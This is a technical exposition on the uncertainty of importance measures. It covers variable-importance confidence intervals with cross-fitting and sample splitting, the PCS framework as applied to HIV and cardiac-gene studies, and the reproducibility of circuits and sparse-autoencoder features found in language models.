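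To estimate $\psi_s$, an analyst fits one flexible model with the variable and another without it, and subtracts one performance from the other. Neither will be the best possible model, but small errors in fitting do little harm. The performance of $f_0$ is at a maximum, where the slope is zero, so using a slightly different rule $f$ costs only

$$\frac{E\big[(f(X)-f_0(X))^2\big]}{\sigma^2}$$

in $R^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. Predictions that are typically off by a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation lower $R^2$ by 0.01, and halving that error reduces the loss to 0.0025. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so the loss becomes negligible if the fitting error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

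### A standard error from the influence function

The influence function, which Hampel introduced to measure the effect of one observation on an estimate, also supplies the standard error. For the difference in $R^2$, the influence of a person with outcome $y$ and variables $x$ is

$$\varphi=\frac{(y-f_{0,s}(x))^2-(y-f_0(x))^2}{\sigma^2}-\psi_s\,\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average outcome. The first term is large for people whose outcomes are much harder to predict without the variable. In a large sample, the estimate is roughly the true importance plus the average of these values, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$.

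Suppose the influence values in the example have a standard deviation of 0.8 and there are 1,000 people. The standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{1000}=0.025$, and the 95 per cent interval is $0.05\pm1.96\times0.025$, or about 0.00 to 0.10. With 4,000 people, the interval would be 0.025 to 0.075.

The formula ignores variation from refitting the two models. Williamson and colleagues say that a bootstrap that keeps the fitted models and resamples only the observations gives similar results. Ignoring refitting is justified in large samples if the models approach the best rules fast enough, but with a few hundred observations it may make the interval too narrow.

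### Cross-fitting

A flexible model can memorise its training data. If it does so both with and without the variable, $R^2$ on those data is 1 each time, and the estimated importance is zero however useful the variable is. Cross-fitting prevents this by always measuring performance on observations that the models have not seen:

1. Divide the data at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit both models to the other four.
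3. Compute the models' performance and the influence values on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each part and average the results.

Williamson and colleagues tested this on simulated data sets with known variable importance, using 1,000 data sets of each size from 100 to 4,000 observations. Without cross-fitting, the intervals from random forests and from the Super Learner, a weighted combination of several kinds of model, contained the true value less often than they should have, even in large samples. With cross-fitting, coverage approached 95 per cent for every model. A probit regression of the correct form did well with or without cross-fitting, because it is too inflexible to overfit much.

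### When the true importance is zero

If a variable is useless, $f_0$ and $f_{0,s}$ are the same rule. The two squared errors in $\varphi$ then cancel for every person, and every influence value is zero because $\psi_s$ is also zero. In practice, the two fitted models still differ slightly by chance. The estimate and its standard error are then both small and produced by fitting error, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. Depending on the models, the usual test's false positive rate for useless variables may be too high or close to zero.

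Williamson and colleagues solve this by measuring the full model's performance on one part of the data and the reduced model's on another. Each performance varies from sample to sample even when the two rules are identical, so the standard error no longer vanishes. If $\eta$ and $\eta_s$ are the standard deviations of the influence values for the two performances, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{n_1}+\frac{\eta_s^2}{n_2}}$$

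where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two parts. This sample splitting is separate from cross-fitting, and an analyst can do both. It fails only in the extreme case where all the variables together predict nothing.

Splitting the sample widens the interval. Suppose $\eta$ and $\eta_s$ are both 0.8 in the example, and the analyst splits the 1,000 people in half. The standard error doubles to 0.051 because each half is smaller and the analyst no longer compares the two models on the same people. An estimate of 0.05 would then have an interval from −0.05 to 0.15. Williamson and colleagues call a more powerful test "an important unresolved need".

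With enough data, even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant. Their test therefore also lets the analyst choose a threshold, such as 0.01, and ask whether the importance exceeds it.

### HIV's resistance to an antibody

VRC01 is an antibody that neutralises many variants of HIV. Two trials tested whether it prevents infection, and its estimated efficacy was 75.4 per cent against the viruses most sensitive to it. The researchers also wanted to know how its efficacy depends on the amino acids in the virus's proteins. There are thousands of these amino acid features, so they needed to choose a smaller number to examine in the trial data.

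Williamson and colleagues analysed 611 viruses that laboratories had made from infected people's blood samples. The outcome was whether a concentration of VRC01 below a set limit neutralised half of the virus. They tested 13 groups of features of the virus's outer protein. For each group, they compared a model that used only geographic region with one that also used the group, so importance here means the gain from adding a group to geography rather than the loss from removing it from the full set of variables. They used the Super Learner with cross-fitting and sample splitting. The table gives the five groups they considered most important, with p-values based on AUC.

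| Group of sites on the virus | p-value |
|---|---|
| Where the virus binds to CD4, a protein on immune cells | $7.0\times10^{-9}$ |
| Where VRC01 binds | $8.1\times10^{-9}$ |
| Sites with enough exposed surface | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ |
| Sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites | $4.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| Sites where sugars attach | $8.1\times10^{-6}$ |

All five p-values are far below 0.0038, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests, 13. The top groups were much the same when the researchers measured importance by accuracy, but the scores and p-values changed greatly. The result for the CD4 binding sites agrees with earlier laboratory experiments, in which changing amino acids there altered the virus's sensitivity to VRC01.

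Testing roughly 800 individual features instead of 13 groups would require a far stricter threshold. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) builds on the same theory to select variables while limiting the expected share of false discoveries.

### Correlated variables

Like the total Sobol' index, this measure gives two near-identical variables scores close to zero, even when the best rule needs one of them. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that importance is hard to define for individual variables in such cases. They recommend using scientific knowledge to group variables likely to be correlated. Another option is a version based on Shapley values, which takes much more computation.

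Comparing each group with geography alone, as in the HIV analysis, avoids scores near zero but can make a group look important merely because it is correlated with the sites that matter. The sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites are correlated with them by definition, so their small p-value may only reflect the importance of the binding sites. To test this, an analyst would have to add them to a model that already includes the binding sites.

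In Williamson and colleagues' simulations, correlation made the true importance harder to interpret but did not otherwise worsen the estimates. The difficulty is therefore in choosing what to estimate.

### Varying the analyst's choices

The confidence interval also takes the analyst's choices as given, including the concentration limit that defined a sensitive virus. Bin Yu's framework for data analysis treats such choices as a source of uncertainty. As Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, describe it, the framework has three principles, which give it the name PCS:

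- Predictability: check a model against reality, usually by predicting new data, before interpreting it.
- Computability: consider computation when collecting data and designing algorithms.
- Stability: repeat the analysis with perturbed data and with other reasonable choices of data cleaning, model and method.

The framework also requires analysts to document their choices and the reasons for them. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in earlier biomedical applications, changing these choices could shift results about as much as bootstrapping the data. If the two sources of variation were equal and independent in the example with 1,000 people, the standard error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the interval would widen from (0.00, 0.10) to (−0.02, 0.12).

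### Searching for interacting heart genes

In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) used PCS to study thickening of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They looked for epistasis, in which the joint effect of two genetic variants differs from the sum of their separate effects. Many earlier reports of epistasis had failed to replicate.

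The data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A neural network measured the left ventricle in heart scans, and the researchers divided its mass by body surface area. They analysed 29,661 unrelated White British people, with 15,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 9,661 for testing. Their method, low-signal signed iterative random forests, has four steps:

1. Reduce about 15 million genetic variants to 1,405 by taking the top 1,000 from each of two programs that test variants one at a time.
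2. Classify hearts as heavy or light and leave out those in between. Do this three times, using the top and bottom 15, 20 and 25 per cent of each sex.
3. Fit a forest to each version and check whether it predicts new cases better than chance.
4. Look for genes and pairs of genes that recur across resampled data and across all three versions.

An iterative random forest is a series of forests in which each new forest gives more weight to the variables that mattered most in the last one. This makes the trees more alike, so variables that interact tend to appear on the same path from the top of a tree to a prediction. The method then searches for variables that appear together on these paths. The "signed" version also records whether the path required a high or a low value of each variable.

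Wang and colleagues changed their study after checking how well their models predicted. They had first tried to predict diagnoses of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart, but dropped that analysis because no model did better than chance. Models that predicted the exact mass of the ventricle did worse than guessing the average. In classifying people into the heavy and light groups, the forest reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies in the two groups) of about 55 per cent, where guessing gives 50. About 2,000 of the 5,000 people in the validation set would be in the top and bottom fifths, which gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The signal is therefore probably real but weak.

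Importance scores for single variants were extremely unstable, partly because neighbouring variants are highly correlated. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped variants by the nearest gene, much as Williamson and colleagues recommend. For each person, they scored a pair of genes by the share of trees that used variants near both genes to classify that person. They then used a permutation test to compare the scores of people with heavy and light hearts. To count as stable, a pair had to appear in more than half of 50 bootstrap repetitions and have a p-value below 0.1 in all three versions.

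Six regions of the genome and three pairs passed. Each pair consisted of the gene *CCDC141* and either *IGF1R*, *TTN* or a region near *TNKS*. None of the variants linked to *IGF1R* had been significant when tested alone. When the researchers excluded 7,371 people with high blood pressure, all three pairs remained stable, but one of the six regions did not.

Passing in all three versions is weaker evidence than passing three independent tests, because everyone in the top 15 per cent is also in the top 20 and 25. For a region with no real effect, the chance of three p-values below 0.1 would be 0.001 if the versions were independent, but 0.1 if they always agreed. If none of the 25 single regions that went forward to this test had a real effect, the expected number of false findings would be between 0.025 and 2.5. Wang and colleagues used the p-values only to rank candidates for laboratory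 work, which is reasonable.

### Silencing the genes in heart cells

For the laboratory tests, the researchers grew heart muscle cells from stem cells. Some cells, derived from a 45-year-old woman, carried a mutation that causes hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and others did not. The researchers silenced one or two genes with short pieces of RNA, then photographed the cells as they flowed through narrow channels. The table shows how much the median cell size fell compared with cells that received an inactive RNA.

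| Silenced | Cells without the mutation | Cells with the mutation |
|---|---|---|
| *CCDC141* | No effect | 3.2% |
| *IGF1R* | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| *CCDC141* and *TTN* | 5.8% | 3.3% |

In cells without the mutation, silencing *CCDC141* made a difference only when *IGF1R* was also silenced, which is consistent with an interaction. In cells with the mutation, the joint reduction of 8.5 per cent equals the sum of the separate reductions, 5.3 and 3.2 per cent, so these figures show no interaction. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report a significant interaction in both kinds of cell, with p-values below 0.0001. They calculated these p-values from a regression on the batches in which silencing had worked best, so the test and the table use partly different data. They also found that *CCDC141* and *TTN* interacted in opposite directions in the two kinds of cell.

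The researchers also applied PCS to the cell measurements. They compared the medians with two tests and reported the largest p-value from any batch. They also compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme cells, to check that clumps of cells were not responsible for the results. Each condition included 13,000 to 52,000 cells, but they came from only two to four batches. The tiny p-values are therefore weak evidence of how cells from other people would respond.

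*Behind the Science* (Kay, 2026), an article from Stanford's medical school, reports that the cells shrank when the team silenced any two of *CCDC141*, *IGF1R* and *TTN*. However, the preprint describes experiments on only two pairs, and includes no test of *IGF1R* with *TTN* or of *CCDC141* with the region near *TNKS*. Silencing a gene also differs from carrying a common variant near it, so the experiments support a role for the genes more directly than for the variants.

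Wang and colleagues also could not repeat the genetic analysis in a second population, because no other large study had both heart scans and genetic data. In tissue from 313 hearts, they found that the activity of the genes linked to these pairs was strongly correlated in healthy hearts and less so in failing ones. Such correlations are consistent with an interaction but do not demonstrate one.

### Sampling error or analytical choices?

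A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true importance in 95 per cent of samples if its assumptions hold. A finding that recurs in three versions of an analysis has no comparable error rate, because nobody drew the versions at random from a defined set.

Still, confidence intervals would have helped little in finding the heart genes. With an accuracy of 55 per cent and a standard error of about one percentage point, a pair of genes that added half a point would be hard to tell from a useless one. Comparing the models with and without the pair on the same people would help, but the test for zero importance loses that advantage. Confidence intervals were practical for the HIV study, which had 13 groups chosen in advance and a much stronger signal. Reanalysis would have been useful there too, because the size of the scores depended so much on whether the researchers used accuracy or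 AUC.

The analyst decides what to perturb in PCS, and so can make a finding look stable by trying only mild changes, or fragile by including unreasonable ones. Wang and colleagues varied the cut-off for a heavy heart between 15 and 25 per cent, but every version started from the same 1,405 variants. The programs had selected those variants for their separate effects, so a pair that matters only in combination might have been excluded before the random forest analysis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of selecting variants could improve the method.

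PCS offers two safeguards. The predictive check excludes models that have learned nothing, although 55 per cent accuracy is not a very demanding standard. Documentation lets readers challenge particular choices, and Wang and colleagues published a long web page explaining theirs. Yu and Kumbier report that PCS did well in simulations where the assumed model was wrong. They judged it by ROC curves, which show how well a method separates real effects from false ones, but not whether its intervals contain the truth as often as they should.

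Defenders of PCS can also point out that a single confidence interval depends on judgement too, since the analyst chose one version of each step and tried no others. This is a good reason to try alternatives, but the share of analyses that agree is still not the probability that the finding is true. An analyst can combine the two approaches by calculating a confidence interval for the variable's importance under each defensible version of the analysis and reporting all the intervals, including any that include zero.

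## Circuits and learned features in language models: do the same parts reappear?

Importance scores can describe a model's internal parts as well as its inputs and training examples. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the computations inside a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. They often report a circuit, a small subnetwork that they hold responsible for the behaviour. They have an advantage over the researchers who studied heart genes because they can read and change any number inside the network. But finding a circuit also involves many choices, and other prompts or settings may produce a different circuit.

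### Swapping one activation at a time

Most language models are transformers. Their attention heads move information between words, and their MLP blocks process it at each word separately. An edge connects each component to every later one that can receive its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for such tests, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges.

In one common task, the model reads a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". To find the circuit for this task, researchers take these steps:

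1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save each component's activation, the list of numbers it outputs.
2. Do the same for a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the activation passing along one edge with the one from the corrupted run.
4. Record the change in the output, such as the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom".
5. Repeat for every edge and for many prompts, and average each edge's scores.
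6. Keep the edges with the largest averages, ignoring the sign, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest.

Write $M_e(x)$ for the activation on edge $e$ when the prompt is $x$, and $Y$ for the output. With a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the edge's score is

$$S(e)=Y\big(x,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big)$$

Scoring every edge of GPT-2 small in this way on 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a first-order approximation instead, much as the influence function replaces retraining. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

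$$\hat S(e)=\nabla_{M_e}Y(x)\cdot\big(M_e(x')-M_e(x)\big)$$

EAP scores all the edges with two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation per prompt. The result is exact if the output is linear in the activation. If the output is the square of an activation that falls from 3 to 1, the true change is −8, but EAP gives $6\times(-2)=-12$. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does for images.

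### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, one tuned to follow instructions. Besides the task with names, they used one where the model must make a verb agree with its noun and another where it must give a later year than the one in the prompt.

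In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact score often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean, so the edge's importance depends heavily on the prompt. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

As with sampled Shapley values, averaging reduces this variation but may not show which of two close scores is higher. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and their scores vary independently. If each edge's standard deviation is half its mean, the averages over 100 prompts are in the wrong order about 23 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this rises to 36 per cent.

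Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each. They also tried new sets of prompts and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between the edge sets of pairs of circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
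| Llama, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama, verbs | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-Instruct, verbs | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Llama-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The bootstrap average is 0.56, but it falls to 0.50 without a GPT-2 circuit that has only one edge and a perfect score. The paraphrase average is 0.80, but it covers only five of the eight rows, and the bootstrap average for those five is 0.43.

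Resampling the same prompts disturbed the circuits more than rewriting them did, which is odd. A fresh sample should normally vary about as much as a bootstrap resample of the same size, so the prompt sets probably differed in other ways too. Llama's circuits for the task with names gave a different answer from the full model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only about 15 per cent in the other two experiments. The table is therefore weak evidence that circuits are more stable under paraphrasing than under resampling.

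Some of the more stable circuits are poor explanations. The two Llama models' circuits for verbs had bootstrap scores of 0.66 and 0.69, but their predictions differed from the full model's on 75 to 80 per cent of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. In their experiments, only the one-edge circuit meets this criterion.

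### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

A circuit can change greatly even when the edge scores change only slightly. Suppose an analyst scores five edges on two samples of prompts and keeps the three highest-scoring edges for each sample.

| Edge | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.50 |

No score changes by more than 0.03, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.99. But the first circuit is A, B and C, while the second is A, D and E, so their Jaccard index is 1/5. Dropping disconnected edges can add to the difference, because it removes a high-scoring edge if the only edge leading on from it falls below the cut-off.

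The analyst's settings can have a similar effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the analysis for the task with years in Llama-Instruct. Summing the scores and patching with average activations produced the median circuit, which had 28 edges. Taking the median of the scores instead and patching with activations from corrupted prompts produced a circuit of 10 edges, whose Jaccard index with the median circuit was 0.086.

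That corresponds to three shared edges. The figure is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since a circuit of 10 edges cannot score above 0.36 against one of 28. Still, seven of the smaller circuit's ten edges were absent from the larger one, and the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts.

These disagreements concern a small part of the network. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings for GPT-2 small on the task with years, the resulting 330 circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. The circuits all leave out the other 32,000 or so edges, but differ in which of the 464 they include.

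Better approximations remove some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose one called CEAP in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. It weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point on the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, whereas EAP-IG weights every point equally, which can misrank edges.

Suppose the output is the square of one activation plus 0.8 times another. As $t$ runs from 0 for the corrupted prompt to 1 for the clean one, the first activation equals $t^2$ and the second equals $t$. Patching the first activation changes the output by 1, and patching the second changes it by 0.8. CEAP gives exactly these scores, while EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, and CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more.

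### Noise or several correct circuits?

Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from non-identifiable circuits. An estimate may be unstable only because the analyst used too few prompts. A circuit is non-identifiable if several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well even with unlimited data, much as several models can fit a data set equally well. The instability measured in their experiments is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it.

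Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, that back each other up. Both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's output is the larger of the two. Patching either head alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although patching both reduces the output to 0. This is the same kind of masking as in the stack-loss data. A program that removes unneeded parts one at a time will remove whichever head it tests first and then have to keep the other. If it always tests them in the same order, it will return the same circuit every time, even though the other circuit is just as good.

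Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence of this in real language models. They used a program of this kind, called ACDC, to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, and the prompts used words from different frequency bands. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but edges found with only one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

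This negative result could mean the tests were too weak to detect a difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two different rules, one for each cue in the prompt. In the six models where direct tests confirmed that the rules used different components, their method detected the difference.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports a much less reassuring result for GPT-2 small on the task with names. Mahale combined published options for seven choices in the analysis, including the metric, the patching method and the number of edges, and obtained 7,561 usable results. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.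 Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and a circuit that small can contain at most 5 per cent of the edges in a 200-edge circuit. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and recorded only which layers they were in, the statements differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. A regulator would probably still find 27 per cent too high.

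The outputs of Mahale's circuits also matched one another barely more often than chance. This seems to contradict Makou and colleagues, but in models above 160 million parameters, their circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy on the task. More than half of Mahale's circuits had qualified on comprehensiveness, a metric that usually measures how much removing a circuit harms the model. A circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task alone. Different circuits may therefore be interchangeable when each can do the task alone, but an analyst has to test this by running each circuit on the other's prompts.

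Averaging over prompts can also hide real differences. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. If half the prompts use edge A and the other half use edge B, the average circuit contains both edges and may be stable under resampling, even though it describes no single prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

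### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against changes to the set of prompts. Their method works with any program for finding circuits:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability $p$, and run the program on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
3. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, such as 95 per cent, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share.
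4. Abstain on every other edge, which leaves it out of the certified circuit.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions of prompts. A random draw avoids all $r$ changed prompts with probability $p^r$, and the program then returns the same circuit as before. An edge's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If it started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

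$$r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}$$

With $\tau=0.95$, the guarantee covers one change if $p=0.6$ and 59 changes if $p=0.99$. The method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but their proof ensures only that certified edges keep their majority. An edge's share could fall from 95 per cent to just over 50, so the method might abstain on that edge if rerun on the edited prompts.

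The only language model they tested was GPT-2 small. They used sets of 100 prompts and certified circuits against 8 to 59 changes. On prompts like those used for discovery, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits and had 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. The largest guarantees require $p=0.99$, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. About 37 per cent of independent draws would contain no prompts at all. If the program returned an empty circuit for those draws, no edge could appear in more than 63 per cent of runs, so none would qualify. The results therefore depend on how the program handles empty draws.

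Certifying a circuit can take little extra computation. On an image network, finding one ordinary circuit took 1.0 second, and 1,000 separate runs took 1,007 seconds. Anani and colleagues reduced the time for a certified circuit to 2.4 seconds by reusing each image's saved scores. The same saving should be possible for EAP-IG, which also averages scores across prompts.

The guarantee does not cover the analyst's other choices. In Mahale's study, using the same random sample of prompts reduced the disagreement between statements by only 0.1 percentage points, while using the same metric reduced it by 14 points. *CIRCUS* (2026) addresses these choices by running the analysis with many settings and recording how often each edge appears, much as the PCS framework recommends. It offers no comparable guarantee.

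### Features that depend on the random seed

Attention heads and MLP blocks are often hard to interpret because one component may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that are easier to describe. An autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

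$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to make $\hat h$ close to $h$. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) and their decoder directions did too.

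In Pythia 160M, only 42 per cent of about 33,000 features were shared between two seeds, and in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of about 131,000. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had nothing similar. Some researchers had hoped that autoencoders would list every feature of a model, so that they could check, for example, whether the model would ever lie. A single dictionary is unlikely to provide such a list if training with another seed produces meaningful features that it lacks.

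Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features reappear by training 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table compares three types of autoencoder with similar numbers of active features. Explained variance measures how well each type reconstructs the layer's activations.

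| Type | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK (keeps the 64 largest values) | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. More training made more features stable, but about 8 per cent of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

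Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but an automatic test could still give their descriptions high scores. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### Proposed remedies

Archetypal autoencoders tie their features to typical examples in the data, and they seemed to give more consistent dictionaries. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to their starting point, which is the same in every run. On Pythia 160M, the distance between dictionaries was 0.20 for ordinary autoencoders with random starting weights, 0.17 for archetypal ones, and 0.11 for ordinary autoencoders that all started from the same cluster centres. Sharing a starting point, like fixing a random seed, makes a dictionary reproducible, but it does not show that other starting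 points would lead to the same features.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires training several autoencoders and can discard useful rare features.

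### Different descriptions of the same model?

Two dictionaries can differ and still describe a model equally well. On a flat map, north and east coordinates locate a point as well as northeast and northwest coordinates do, although the two systems share no direction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features behave somewhat like this. Few reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space with every seed.

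Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although the autoencoders partly recovered the plane itself. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

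*CircuitSteer* (2026) compared circuits from two samples of examples in Gemma-2-2B and found Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77 for the two behaviours tested. The researchers also averaged each circuit's feature directions to make vectors for changing the model's behaviour. These vectors were nearly the same for both samples, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. An average depends little on which edges are in the circuit.

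*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared circuits made of learned features across seeds. Matching each feature with one counterpart gave a reconstruction score of 0.22, while allowing combinations of several features raised it to 0.57. A list of matching features therefore misses much of what the two seeds share. Cut-offs caused further losses, mostly of features that fell just below them, as with edges B to E in the example.

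However, 0.57 is far from a complete match, so the two dictionaries are not just two versions of the same circuit. Two descriptions can also differ in usefulness even if they give equally good reconstructions. If most points lie due north or due east of the origin, north and east coordinates describe each with one number, while the other system needs two. That is a good reason to prefer the simpler description, but there may be no such reason when many features share a few dimensions.

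Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the claim. If the dictionary changes, it can still be true that a region of activation space affects refusals, but the claim that a model has exactly three features for refusing requests holds only if the same three features reappear.

### Larger models

These tests cover models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest model in the circuit experiments was Pythia-2.8B, used by Wu and colleagues. The largest in the autoencoder experiments was Llama 3 8B. *CIRCUS* leaves larger language models as an open question, as do Anani and colleagues.

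Evidence on how model size affects stability is limited. Méloux and colleagues found less stable circuits in Llama than in GPT-2 small, but only the task with names allows a useful comparison under the bootstrap, because GPT-2's circuit for verbs had one edge. The two models also differ in design and training data. Paulo and Belrose found fewer shared features in Llama 3 8B than in Pythia, but their dictionary for Llama was four times as large, and larger dictionaries had less overlap even within Pythia.

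The causes of instability probably carry over to larger models better than the percentages do. A larger network usually has more edges, so more of them may have scores close to the cut-off, and it may have more backup components. More prompts reduce sampling noise at any model size but do not remove the ambiguity that backup components create. Researchers who find a circuit in a larger model therefore need to repeat the search on that model with other prompts and settings, and test whether the resulting circuits can replace one another.
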